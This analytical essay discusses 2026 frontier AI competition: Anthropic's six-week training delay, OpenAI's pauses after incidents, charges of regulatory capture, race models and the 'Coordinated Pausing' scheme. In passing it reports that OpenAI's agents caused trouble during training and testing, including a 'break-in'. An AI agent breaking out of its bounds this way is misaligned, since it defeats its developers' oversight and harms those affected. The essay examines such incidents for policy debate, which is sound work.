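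Competition with China makes any American slowdown harder to defend. Amodei wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China, but almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival. On these figures, other American companies are the more immediate commercial threat. Amodei wants to protect the lead over China by keeping export controls while seeking an agreement on safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

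### The charge of self-interest

Critics of the July statement accused the signatories of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit the companies the rules are supposed to restrain. They also complained of virtue signalling and naivety about China, and said the industry could stop the work itself instead of asking Washington to do it. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) found merit in all of these criticisms. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* makes a similar charge in its title, that Amodei's doomsday fears "conveniently crush his competition".

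Rules can favour large companies without mentioning them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that embedded evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year. That is about 0.02% of revenue for Anthropic, which has revenue of $81 billion a year, but 4% for a start-up with revenue of $500 million. A law that applied only to the most capable models would spare most start-ups but still burden a small company trying to build one.

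But not all of Amodei's proposals favour Anthropic. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to stay liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they have followed every federal rule. A company that only wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would have little reason to ask for either. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that agreement between such bitter rivals was itself a warning worth taking seriously.

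The complaint that companies could just stop is harder to answer. A company that slowed down alone could fall behind the others, but its own models would still become less dangerous. Amodei argues that Anthropic does more good by leading a "race to the top". Mowshowitz, who had earlier accused Anthropic of breaking promises in its safety policy, replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence in order to lead. He considers even the safety standards Anthropic is racing towards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think pursuing them this way justifies the race to superintelligence.

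A company can also make the same proposal out of self-interest or sincerity. As in the earlier example of the monitors, even a purely selfish company may want a rule that binds its rivals too. The content of the rule and who enforces it matter more than the motives of the people asking for it.

### Do the delays contradict the race models?

In the simplest race models, evenly matched rivals that act independently do almost no costly safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic were closely matched throughout this period, yet both delayed training.

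OpenAI's pauses are easier to explain. Both followed incidents, and the two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, though the largest run waited longer. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by early September, and on 8 September *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) promoted it as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI drew level with Anthropic on Epoch AI's index in November, despite the second pause and the cancellation of GPT-6.1. The company said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but published no estimate of it.

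The simple models also leave out a reason to pause. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster can happen only after somebody wins the race. But OpenAI's agents caused trouble during training and testing, and OpenAI took much of the blame. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits, stricter government controls and more resignations. A company that cares only about its own profits might pause to avoid those consequences, even with a rival close behind.

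Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to reconcile with those models, because Amodei says no incident caused it. The delay probably also cost Anthropic money. At its current revenue, the company earns about $9.3 billion in six weeks. If its next AI model would have raised sales by 10%, an invented figure, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $930 million, plus the business of any customers who left for good. The $930 million is only a little over 1% of a year's revenue.

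The delay might also have set Anthropic back less than it appears. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish when the computers stopped pretraining and what they ran instead.

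The reader who had mentioned Anthropic's transfers of researchers suggested a different explanation for its delay. American companies had made it harder for Chinese developers to train on the outputs of American models, so Anthropic may have felt less pressure from China. OpenAI had also lost time to its own safety problems that autumn. If Anthropic was responding to either of these, its delay fits the race models fairly well, because they predict more caution when rivals are further behind. The delay would also fit a model in which companies respond to each other's restraint. But Amodei said the reason was a higher standard of safety, and there is no direct evidence that Anthropic was responding to OpenAI.

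These delays were also much shorter than the slowdown Amodei says the world needs. He hoped for an extra year or two, far more than six weeks. A delay at one company also doesn't give the whole industry six more weeks, because its rivals can keep training. So the evidence contradicts the prediction that close rivals will do almost nothing alone, but not the prediction that they need a common rule before making large sacrifices.

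### What the signatories knew about competition

The July statement counts against the claim that safety researchers forget about competition. The signatories included Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and several other leading safety experts, alongside executives and researchers who make models more capable. They asked for tools to slow down frontier AI development as a whole, not just a better way to align one company's model. In August Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and another signatory, said the industry needed to coordinate "across labs and across countries".

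Researchers had worked on this problem before the break-in. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from 2023, proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or others test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work too.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
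5. Work resumes only when it meets certain safety thresholds.

In August 2026 OpenAI carried out something like the second step when it slowed down over Astra. The scheme broke down at the third step, when Anthropic, which knew about Astra's possible grade, argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The paper had identified the part of a joint pause that would require rivals to act together, but the simplest version of its scheme relied on public pressure to make them do it, and that pressure wasn't enough in August.

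Signing a statement about competition doesn't show that a researcher considers it when choosing technical projects. Many people signed only after the break-in had made the danger obvious. But the tools they asked for are partly technical. For example, a company that promises to stop a training run needs a way to prove to its rivals that the run has stopped, without revealing the model's weights or the company's research secrets. A researcher who assumed there was only one developer, and a careful one, would have no reason to work on that problem.
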